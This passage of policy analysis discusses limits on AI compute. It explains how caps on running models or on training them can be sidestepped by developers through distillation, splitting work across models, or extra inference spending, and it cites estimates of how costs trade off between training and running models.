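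Stored answers help only with questions that someone anticipated, but training can also make a model more efficient at new ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that developers can cut the computation needed to run a model by a factor of about ten if they use ten to a hundred times as much in training. They can train a small model for much longer than usual, or use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. A limit that applied only to running models would give developers a strong reason to do both.

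The matrix bound applies to every arithmetic circuit, however much computation went into designing it, so no amount of training gets a system below n^(9/4)/2 operations if the matrices are new. More training could raise the limit of 50 million tokens per second, however, by producing a smaller model that writes faster.

Aguirre closes part of this gap by including training in the total for each output. The rule would still have to specify whether a small model's total includes the training of the large model it imitates. If it does not, developers could divide the work among several models, each within the cap. They could also run a thousand research experiments of 10^26 FLOP each, using a hundred times the cap in total without any single model exceeding it. Barnett considers a cap that would avoid this problem by limiting all the operations one organisation performs in a period, for example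 to 10^21 FLOP per month. It would count failed experiments as well as successful ones, but inspectors would have to monitor far more than the largest training runs.

A rule that limits only training leaves the opposite gap. A finished model can often do better by writing longer chains of reasoning or making many attempts, without adding to its training compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that roughly half of the progress on the PhD-level science test was associated with higher spending on running the models. The cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, even as the price of reaching any given score fell. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to have a version of o3 solve a set of visual puzzles.
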